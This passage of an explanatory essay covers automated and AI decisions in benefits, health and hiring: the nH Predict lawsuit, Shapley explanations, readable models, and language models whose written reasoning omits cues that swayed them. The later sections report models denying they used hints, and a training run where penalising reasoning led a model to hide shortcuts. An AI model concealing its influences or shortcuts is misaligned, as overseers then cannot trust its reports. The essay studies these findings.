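The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to refuse care. The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a support tool for planning care. It says that the company's roughly 2,000 care coordinators may approve care, but only its 122 or so medical directors, all doctors, may deny it.

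If that account is correct, a doctor still made every decision but may not have been free to ignore the prediction. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

#### The 90% figure

The 90% error rate that news coverage often gives for nH Predict is not an estimate of how often the tool was wrong. It comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. This is the selective-labels problem again, because the outcome is known only for denials that patients appealed, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

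Broader figures still suggest that many mistakes go unchallenged. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, counting decisions made with and without AI. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. This supports the plaintiffs' suspicions, but because the company introduced both at the same time, the increase does not show what the tool contributed.

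#### What the court will let the plaintiffs see

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. They depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

This narrowing limits what the plaintiffs can learn. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. But it may withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines, which the court did not consider relevant to a claim of broken contract. The families could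 therefore win without finding out why the tool predicted a particular number of days.

The case is still far from a verdict. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denied most of the allegations. At that time, the court had not yet decided whether the families could sue on behalf of other patients.

In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking to sue on behalf of others and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates are likely to slip, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose extending the other deadlines.

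### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with almost no income. They can apply only online, and the social security agency automatically checks government databases and their bank accounts. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the system treated any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. Applicants could also appeal only online.

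This was a fixed rule, not a prediction, so there was no complicated model to explain. A woman whose sister had lent her money for food could have understood the mistake at once, but she had little chance to correct it. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Errors don't explain the whole drop, because the government also changed the income limit.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

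### Trade secrets

Companies that sell scoring systems say disclosure would let competitors copy their work. This is a real commercial interest, but it justifies less secrecy than agencies often allow. A court can let a claimant's expert examine the formula and forbid the expert to share it. An agency can also require disclosure in the purchase contract.

Some refusals cover information that would be of little use to a competitor. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked agencies about the fraud-detection product Fraudcaster. Some agencies sent contracts that required the seller to test whether the product worked. When the group asked for the test results, agencies resisted or called them proprietary or confidential. A claimant could use the software's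 error rate to question an accusation of fraud, and a competitor could hardly rebuild the software from that figure.

Such secrecy can do serious harm. Michigan's MiDAS system accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud over two years without any human involvement, and Gilman reports that an audit found 93% of the accusations wrong. Ten years after MiDAS launched, a lawyer who had represented some of the accused told Feathers that he still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

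### Would fraudsters adapt?

Governments more often argue that dishonest people would use a published model to avoid detection. The UK benefits department gives this reason for its redactions, as the Dutch government did for SyRI. How convincing it is depends on which features a claimant can change, and at what cost. France's published formula offers some examples:

| Feature | What a claimant would have to do to lower the score |
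|---|---|
| Child over 19 | Leave the child off the claim, and perhaps lose benefits |
| Large total benefits | Claim less money |
| Repeated moves on and off the minimum-income benefit | Change a record that the agency already holds |
| Low income | Earn more, or report income that the state can check |

None of these is an attractive way to cheat. Features based on behaviour, such as how often someone phones the agency or how they word an application, are much easier to change, so the case for keeping them secret is stronger. But they also tend to have the weakest connection to whether someone is entitled to a benefit.

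Secrecy is easier to justify against organised criminals. Someone who applies with a stolen identity can invent an age, a family and an income to suit the model. Gilman cites an official estimate that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, and says criminal groups were responsible for much of it. Secrecy gives some protection, though a group that files hundreds of applications can learn from which ones succeed, which an honest claimant with one application cannot do.

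The clearest evidence of harm from disclosure comes from Colombia, which used a poverty score to decide who qualified for social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, compared scores from before and after local officials received the formula in the late 1990s. Afterwards, a suspiciously large number of households scored just on the qualifying side of the threshold. The effect was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were trading eligibility for votes. The fear of manipulation is therefore justified in some settings, although in this case the formula went to officials, not the public.

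In Idaho and Arkansas, by contrast, disclosure exposed faults that the states had missed or ignored. Rotterdam's release also revealed serious problems, but it cannot show whether claimants would have adapted, because the city had already stopped using the model. France published its current formula only in January 2026, so it is too early to tell there. CNAF could find out by continuing to check some households at random. If large overpayments became more common among low-scoring households, that would suggest people were gaming the formula.

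An agency can also tell people that a model selected them, and which facts counted most, without publishing every weight. European law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Once an agency has permanently retired a model, fraudsters can no longer use its formula to avoid detection, but people the agency wrongly accused may still need the formula to clear their names.

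## Explanations computed from the model, and what they miss

An agency has to work out which facts counted most before it can tell a claimant. It can do this with France's published formula by reading the multipliers, but Rotterdam's 500 decision trees can't be read this way. For such complex models, data scientists use feature attribution. Typically, a second program runs many altered copies of a person's file through the model, records how the results change, and gives each feature a share of the score.

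### How Shapley values divide a score

One leading method uses the Shapley value, which in game theory divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between one person's score and the average score.

The calculation starts from the average, which is the best guess about a person before anyone opens the file. It then reveals the person's features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected score. Because the order affects the result, the calculation goes through every possible order and takes each feature's average. In symbols, the Shapley value of feature i is

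φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include i, where |S| is the number of features in S and n is the total number of features. v(S) is the expected score given only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in expected score from adding i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the person's score minus the average score.

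*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that v(S) can be defined in several ways, which give very different results. The method therefore doesn't give a single answer, although its supporters often cite a theorem that it is the only one to meet certain reasonable conditions, such as giving equal credit to features that contribute equally.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

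A model needs a value for every feature, so the program must fill in those it hasn't revealed yet. The marginal version takes these values from random people in the data, while the conditional version takes them only from people who share the features already revealed.

Suppose half of a city's claimants live in its northern district. All of them belong to one ethnic minority, and nobody from that minority lives elsewhere. The model scores everyone in the district 1 and everyone else 0, so the average score is 0.5. An auditor wants to explain why a woman from the district scored 1, and lists both her district and her ethnicity as features.

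| Features revealed | Expected score, marginal version | Expected score, conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neighbourhood only | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, neighbourhood raises the expected score by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and ethnicity never changes that score, so neighbourhood gets a credit of 0.5 and ethnicity gets 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first raises the expected score by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of 0.25 over the two orders. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the same calculation with abstract variables.

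Both answers are correct. The marginal version shows that the woman's score would stay the same if an official changed her recorded ethnicity but left her address alone. The conditional version shows that, in this city, knowing her ethnicity is enough to predict her score exactly. An auditor who reads only the marginal result sees no ethnicity effect, even though everyone in the minority scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

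Researchers disagree about which version to use. Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal one because it describes what the inputs cause the model to do. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the conditional version could lead a fairness analyst to think a model uses a feature that it doesn't. When they tested it on a diabetes model that used only three of ten available features, it also assigned importance to the other seven. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) sets out the opposing view that someone looking for redlining, the denial of services to minority neighbourhoods, needs to find indirect influence.

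Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, which seems right. A claimant who wants to know whether correcting a record would lower her score needs the marginal version. The concern behind indirect discrimination is a rule's effect on a group, and the conditional version is closer to that.

Even so, the conditional figure is a poor measure of that effect. If the auditor also lists postcode, and postcode coincides with the district, then ethnicity, district and postcode split the credit, and ethnicity's share drops from 0.25 to 0.17. With ten such proxies, its share would be below 0.05, although nobody's score has changed. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about duplicate features, noting that two fairness audits of one model could produce different numbers.

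Each version also has practical problems. The marginal version scores people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 19-year-old child, and a model's output for them may be meaningless. Calculating the conditional version exactly requires estimates for every possible set of features, and Rotterdam's 315 features form more than 10⁹⁴ sets. It also requires data on ethnicity.

### When explanations disagree

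*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that correlated features are a problem for many explanation methods besides Shapley values. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including one of COMPAS scores with only seven features. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.

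Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Some measure how much a small change in a feature would change the score, while others measure how far the feature has moved the score from a baseline. If a claimant's income is exactly average, the second kind may attribute none of an unusual score to income, even though a small pay rise would change that score a lot. But someone who receives just one ranking cannot tell which kind of method produced it, and the experts had no good way to choose between methods either. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing what to do.

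Small choices in preparing the data can also change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, held the classifier fixed and grouped one continuous feature into bands. Depending on the test, the Shapley-based attributions changed a lot in between 45% and 94% of cases while the predicted class stayed the same. A letter that gives age as the main reason for a check might therefore have given a different reason if a technician had stored ages differently.

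Attributions carry information about a model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested four methods by trying to rebuild each model's predictions using only its explanations. Shapley-based explanations did best on real datasets with correlated features. However, two established measures of explanation quality failed a basic test, and one of them scored a deliberately damaged explanation higher than the intact one. An agency therefore can't rely on a good quality score alone.

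In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, which they want researchers to report alongside the result. They also warn that people can manipulate attributions, so a biased model may appear unbiased.

### What people notice

An accurate explanation does not protect people from a biased model if its readers miss the bias. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw predictions from a model that favoured men. It predicted that three of every five men would repay on time, but only two of every five women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which revealed gender indirectly because some were women's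 colleges. Some also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

Participants were more likely to recognise the model as unfair when the chart showed gender counting against women. A chart that showed the university instead made no significant difference to how fair they thought the model was. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who did not. Some seem to have adopted the model's bias as their own opinion. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

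The researchers then told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of them which colleges were mostly for women. Approvals of women rose among people who had the university chart, but this only offset the chart's effect, since their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had seen neither the chart nor the warning.

More information can make people less critical. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass, then showed its predictions to 83 people. Those who saw the most supporting detail, all of it accurate but useless for judging fairness, agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Nobody fully worked out the rule, but 12 of the 28 people who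 saw the least detail noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups.

Direct warnings about bias look more promising. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone. But the gain over recommendations without the chart was marginal, and the researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. They also generated the bias figures at random. In a real agency, someone would first have to measure the bias, which an attribution chart does not do.

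### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that agencies should use models simple enough to read instead of trying to explain complex ones. She reasons that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody can be sure when. This argument works best against explanations that imitate a complex model with a simpler one. A Shapley value can mislead even when it is exact, because readers misunderstand what it measures.

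Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one error. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which some judges may not realise. She compares it with a short list of rules that a computer fitted to data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
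2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. With a model like this, Glenn Rodríguez could have seen immediately whether the wrong answer in his assessment mattered.

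Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. Under her weaker proposal, organisations that introduce an opaque model would have to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. She concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, that companies would struggle to profit from a formula anyone can copy, and that too broad a ban could drive useful products away.

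#### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth for data arranged in tables with meaningful features, which describes most benefits and court records. A large test in heart-disease screening supports her claim. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, with TabICL, a large pretrained model. The readable model scored 0.843 and TabICL scored 0.844. The readable model took a tenth of a second to produce predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

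Other results are less favourable to interpretable models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin. Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets in which the pretrained model TabPFN-3.5 won 92% of its comparisons. A win rate shows how often a model comes out ahead but not by how much, so an agency can't use it to work out how many more correct decisions it would get.

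An agency can find out by testing readable models on its own data, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require. It should try several, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found none that was consistently best at sorting cases into categories. The paper also found that methods designed to produce the shortest rules took much longer to train.

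#### What reading the rule leaves open

Because the Florida list is readable, anyone can see that it treats men aged 18 to 20 differently from women of the same age, and can object. The third rule is harder to judge because it does not mention race, but Rudin notes that criminal history correlates with race in all her datasets. To decide whether the rule is fair, someone would have to find out how many people in each group have more than three prior offences, how often police arrest them again, and how much those records reflect police patrols rather than crime.

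Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment used a readable logistic regression, but a chart of how the model worked did not help people spot the bias that came through women's colleges. France and Amsterdam also chose readable models, and people still had to compare groups to see whom the scores put at a disadvantage.

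## Language models whose written reasoning leaves out what moved them

A language model can explain a decision in plain English, which a set of 500 decision trees cannot. Many models now write several paragraphs of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is part of the model's output, not a record of the calculation that produced the decision, so a detail can change the decision without appearing in the text. An official who has struggled with attribution charts may still mistake a language model for the readable model that Rudin wanted, because its reasoning is easy to read.

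### Group cues in ordinary text

People choose the features used in a conventional score, but a language model takes in a whole document, such as a case note or a transcript. It converts the words into lists of numbers called activations, transforms them through many layers of calculation, and uses the result to predict one word after another. Because developers train it on huge amounts of human writing, the activations reflect which words tend to occur together. A first name, a dialect, a street or a childhood in a refugee camp can therefore act as a proxy feature, much as language skill did in Rotterdam, but developers cannot remove it by deleting a column.

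Suppose a council uses a language model to sort requests for hardship payments. A note records that a claimant missed two appointments and then rang to apologise. If the claimant's address is in a wealthy suburb, the model writes that the call shows good engagement and recommends payment. If the same note comes with an address on a poor estate, the model writes that the missed appointments suggest poor engagement and recommends a review. Neither explanation misstates the note, so a supervisor would have to see both to notice the effect of the address.

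The same point can be put in terms of probabilities. Let g be the cue (here the address), x the rest of the file, r the reasoning and D the decision. The model writes r first and D second, so

P(D | x, g) = Σ P(r | x, g) × P(D | x, g, r)

where the sum covers every reasoning text the model could write. The cue appears in both factors. It can change which reasoning the model writes, as in the example, and it can also change the decision that follows a given piece of reasoning. In neither case does r have to contain the address.

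Training probably does little to make a language model write down what influenced its answer. People rarely write down that an address made them suspicious, so the model has few examples to learn from. Developers then train the model to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters are unlikely to prefer an answer that cites somebody's ethnicity. This can teach the model to leave out ethnicity without reducing ethnicity's effect on the answer.

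### Changing one detail

In the basic experiment, researchers change only one detail in a file and run the model on both versions. They repeat this with many files and compare the decisions. Then they read the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed and count how often it mentions the detail.

A hypothetical model processes 1,000 applications twice, under two different names. It approves 620 under the first name and 560 under the second, a gap of six percentage points. Seventy applications succeed only under the first name and 10 only under the second. If the model's reasoning mentions the name in 4 of these 80 cases, the disclosure rate is 5%. The 10 reversals show that almost any change of wording can change a close decision, so the group associated with the name may not explain all 80 cases, but a consistent gap in one direction is harder to attribute to chance.

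Early versions of the experiment used hints about the right answer instead of cues about people. Miles Turpin and three colleagues published the best-known one, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes the founding result of this research: models shifted their answers towards one suggested in the text, but didn't mention the suggestion in their reasoning. Turpin's team also tested for social bias and found that models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

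In 2025 Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in writing, and found that they often left out hints they had used. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hint in the question when it had demonstrably used one. An auditor who only asked such a model whether a hint had affected its answer would be falsely reassured.

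Researchers can easily count omissions when they use hints, because they know exactly what they planted. But hints are a less natural test of bias, since a benefits file does not normally contain a suggested answer.

### Dialect as a cue

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They gave social media posts in African American English and standard American English to 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. One dataset paired each of 2,019 posts with a translation that kept its meaning, so "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". None of the prompts mentioned race.

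The researchers put each post into an unfinished sentence about the kind of person who would say it, and measured how probable various adjectives were as the next word. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the African American English version and 1% after the standard English version, the model associated it twice as strongly with African American English. They did the same with occupations, and the models linked standard English to jobs such as professor and economist, and African American English to jobs such as cook and guard.

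The researchers then gave the models hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a post by the defendant. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the post was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The researchers also tested whether the models were reacting to any dialect, or to any departure from standard grammar, and concluded that neither could adequately explain the results.

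When prompts named African Americans openly, GPT-4's strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but with the dialect alone they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback, by rating such adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for open mentions, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for dialect. An agency that tested a model by asking what it associates with different ethnic groups would miss most of this bias.

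The trials are unrealistic, since no court would convict somebody based on one post. The models also could not write out any reasoning, so the experiment shows the effect of a cue but not whether an explanation would have disclosed it. These models are several generations old. But the method suits public services well, because claimants, patients and suspects speak in their own words, and a transcript preserves their dialect even after their names are removed.

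### Hiring decisions and the reasons given for them

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide the clearest test of both hidden reasoning and proxy variables. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and had models decide whom to interview. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes some of the models tested.

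Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. This seemed to work in a minimal version of the task, where the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and public statement about its culture. With details about Meta, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed racial gaps of six to nine percentage points when they answered only yes or no.

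These gaps disappeared when the models wrote their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Across all the models and scenarios, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers cut the language about diversity in Meta's statement that might have explained this direction.

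Neither keyword searches of the reasoning nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the conditions with a significant gap. Claude 4 Sonnet was a harder test, because Anthropic had specifically trained it to reason in writing and earlier work suggested that such models disclose more. In one scenario it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The researchers examined its reasoning for the 63 résumés where the decision changed with the candidate's apparent group, and none of it acknowledged race or gender.

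Some of those 63 decisions may have changed only because the wording changed. The instruction not to discriminate may also have discouraged any mention of race, though a real employer or agency would presumably give the same instruction. Even if both are true, the written reasoning fails as a safeguard, because a supervisor who read all of it would have found no sign of the 10-point gap.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. In another test, the researchers left the résumés anonymous but added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Some versions named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. This result is less clear-cut than the one for names because the colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige.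 The researchers tried to correct for this, and their analysis suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

#### A correction inside the model

Karvonen and Marks reasoned that if instructions were unreliable, it might be better to remove the information about race and gender from the activations. They used a separate set of invented scenarios about people of different groups. At each layer of the model they averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the result. This gave a direction u, of length 1, along which the groups differ. The correction then replaces every activation v with

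v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 4 and 2, then b is 3, and résumés whose activations measure 4.2 and 1.9 both move to 3. The rest of each activation doesn't change, so it should keep most of the information about skills and experience.

The researchers tried this on four models whose internal workings are open to outsiders. It kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also shrank the gap between colleges, even though they had derived the direction from a dataset unrelated to colleges. This is their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the alumni line. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 points, for Mistral Small, and 3.7 points, for the smaller of two Gemma-3 models.

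Altering the model's activations is a more promising fix than adding instructions, but it has practical limits. An agency that uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot alter the activations itself and would have to rely on the supplier. The study covered only race (Black and white) and sex (male and female), so other protected characteristics would need their own directions. In medicine, the method could do harm because a patient's sex is sometimes relevant to the diagnosis.

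### Recommendations in the emergency department

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on medical decisions, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* says the team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details but different patient backgrounds. TechTarget reported that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that one version of each gave no patient background. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six per model for each version of a case. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* explains that the researchers compared these with doctors' judgements and with the same model's answer to the version without a patient background.

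The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment at about six or seven times the comparison rate. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for poorer patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns appeared in all nine models and were not justified by clinical guidelines.

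Some labels can matter to good care. A homeless patient may have nowhere clean to change a dressing, so a doctor might reasonably keep them in hospital. But that does not explain why income should affect the choice of scan. Unnecessary care can also do harm, because a psychiatric assessment can delay treatment for the patient's original complaint and an invasive procedure carries its own risks.

With 1.7 million answers, even tiny differences would be statistically significant, so the size of each gap matters more than whether it exists. Mount Sinai describes the changes as occasional. The experiment measured only the models' recommendations, so it adds to the evidence that group labels affect decisions but doesn't show what the models would have written to justify those decisions.

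Drug advertisements, another kind of irrelevant text, can influence AI treatment recommendations, according to a study Mount Sinai announced in November 2026.

### Summaries that shape somebody else's decision

Much of the documented use of language models in public services is in paperwork. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, notes that health and care services in the US and UK use them to write up recordings of visits and condense long case notes. In its spring 2024 budget, the British government estimated that language models could save clinicians time worth £500 million to £850 million a year. The Home Affairs Committee lists transcription among police uses in its current inquiry. In child welfare, *The Accuracy Trap* used a language model to judge the notes themselves.

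A tool that only summarises records can influence a decision to refuse care, although it doesn't make that decision. A person's records can go back decades, and a care manager with ten minutes to spare will probably decide from the summary. If the summary omits a serious illness, the manager has no particular reason to look for it, even though no reasoning was used to hide it.

Rickman tested this with real records from a London council. He took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs and used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to write a second version of each with the person's gender changed. He excluded texts that would not make sense after the change, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, and pairs whose wording differed in anything other than gender, which left 617 pairs. Four models summarised each version at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

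Two of the models date from 2019 and two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024. The table shows how often the two newer models used words related to three themes. The original texts used these words equally often for men and women.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
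| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men and 8% more about mental health. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma's average differences were modest, but some individual summaries differed a great deal. Gemma wrote that a man had gone into hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". For an otherwise identical woman, it wrote "subsequent health complications". It used the word "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex", usually about someone's medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It often described women as managing "despite" their impairments.

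Rickman checked whether the model had invented illnesses for the men. The four models added a diagnosis that was not in the original only 18 times out of about 1.6 million opportunities, so the difference came mainly from details left out of the women's summaries.

Software that rates the tone of a text scored Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. Judging bias by tone alone would have been misleading, because councils allocate care by need, and a cheerful summary of a very ill woman could lead them to give her less care. The study did not measure whether care managers would have done so, and a visit in person might correct a mistaken first impression, though Rickman doubts it would do so entirely.

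The texts were also short, no more than 500 words, and the models were small enough to run on the limited hardware in Rickman's secure computing environment. Larger models with longer records might do better or worse. Still, the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 shows that a council could have avoided this bias by choosing a different model of similar size. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* draws the same conclusion and calls the choice of model a clinical decision in itself.

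### When reasoning is worth reading

A model's answer sometimes does depend on its written reasoning. Suppose a model has to decide whether a household earns less than €800 a month. It writes that €410 and €380 make €790 and that the household qualifies. If somebody changes the written total to €890 and the model then refuses the claim, its decision depended on that total. Researchers use such changes to test whether models rely on their written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how one team cut short, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models, then checked whether the answers changed.

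Karvonen and Marks suggest that results differ so much between tasks because only some tasks require written steps. When a model cannot solve a problem in one go, its answer depends on those steps, so they are informative. Screening résumés does not require them, and a model can give a plausible reason for almost any verdict. Most of the judgements in earlier sections, about whether someone is cooperative, risky or in need, look more like résumé screening than arithmetic. A benefits agency might therefore place some trust in a model's account of an income calculation, but much less in its account of why a claimant seemed unreliable.

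Faithfulness also varies with the type of model. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. That study used only multiple-choice questions and one kind of hint, a suggested answer in the prompt. Results for Claude 4 Sonnet show that the advantage does not necessarily extend to race and gender. Other work in the same review found that reasoning is much more useful for monitoring in some model families than in others, and that a model can appear faithful while omitting a key factor.

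There is also a dispute about what counts as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In the hardship example, the model may really have weighed the missed appointments, in which case its reasoning describes a real step. All explanations leave something out, especially short ones, so this is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception. It is a weaker answer to the claimant, who complains that the model weighed the appointments differently because of her address. For her purposes, a faithful explanation has to include the effect of the address.

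#### Punishing the mention

Training a model not to write anything objectionable in its reasoning may lead it to leave more of its objectionable behaviour unmentioned. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

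These were shortcuts in carrying out tasks, and the run tested nothing about race or sex, but the risk with discrimination is similar. If a supplier penalises reasoning that mentions ethnicity, the model may stop mentioning it but still be influenced by it, much as human feedback improved GPT-3.5's open statements about African Americans but not its reactions to their dialect. Auditors would then lose one of the few visible signs that a model had used a protected characteristic.

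### Gaps that change with the model and the task

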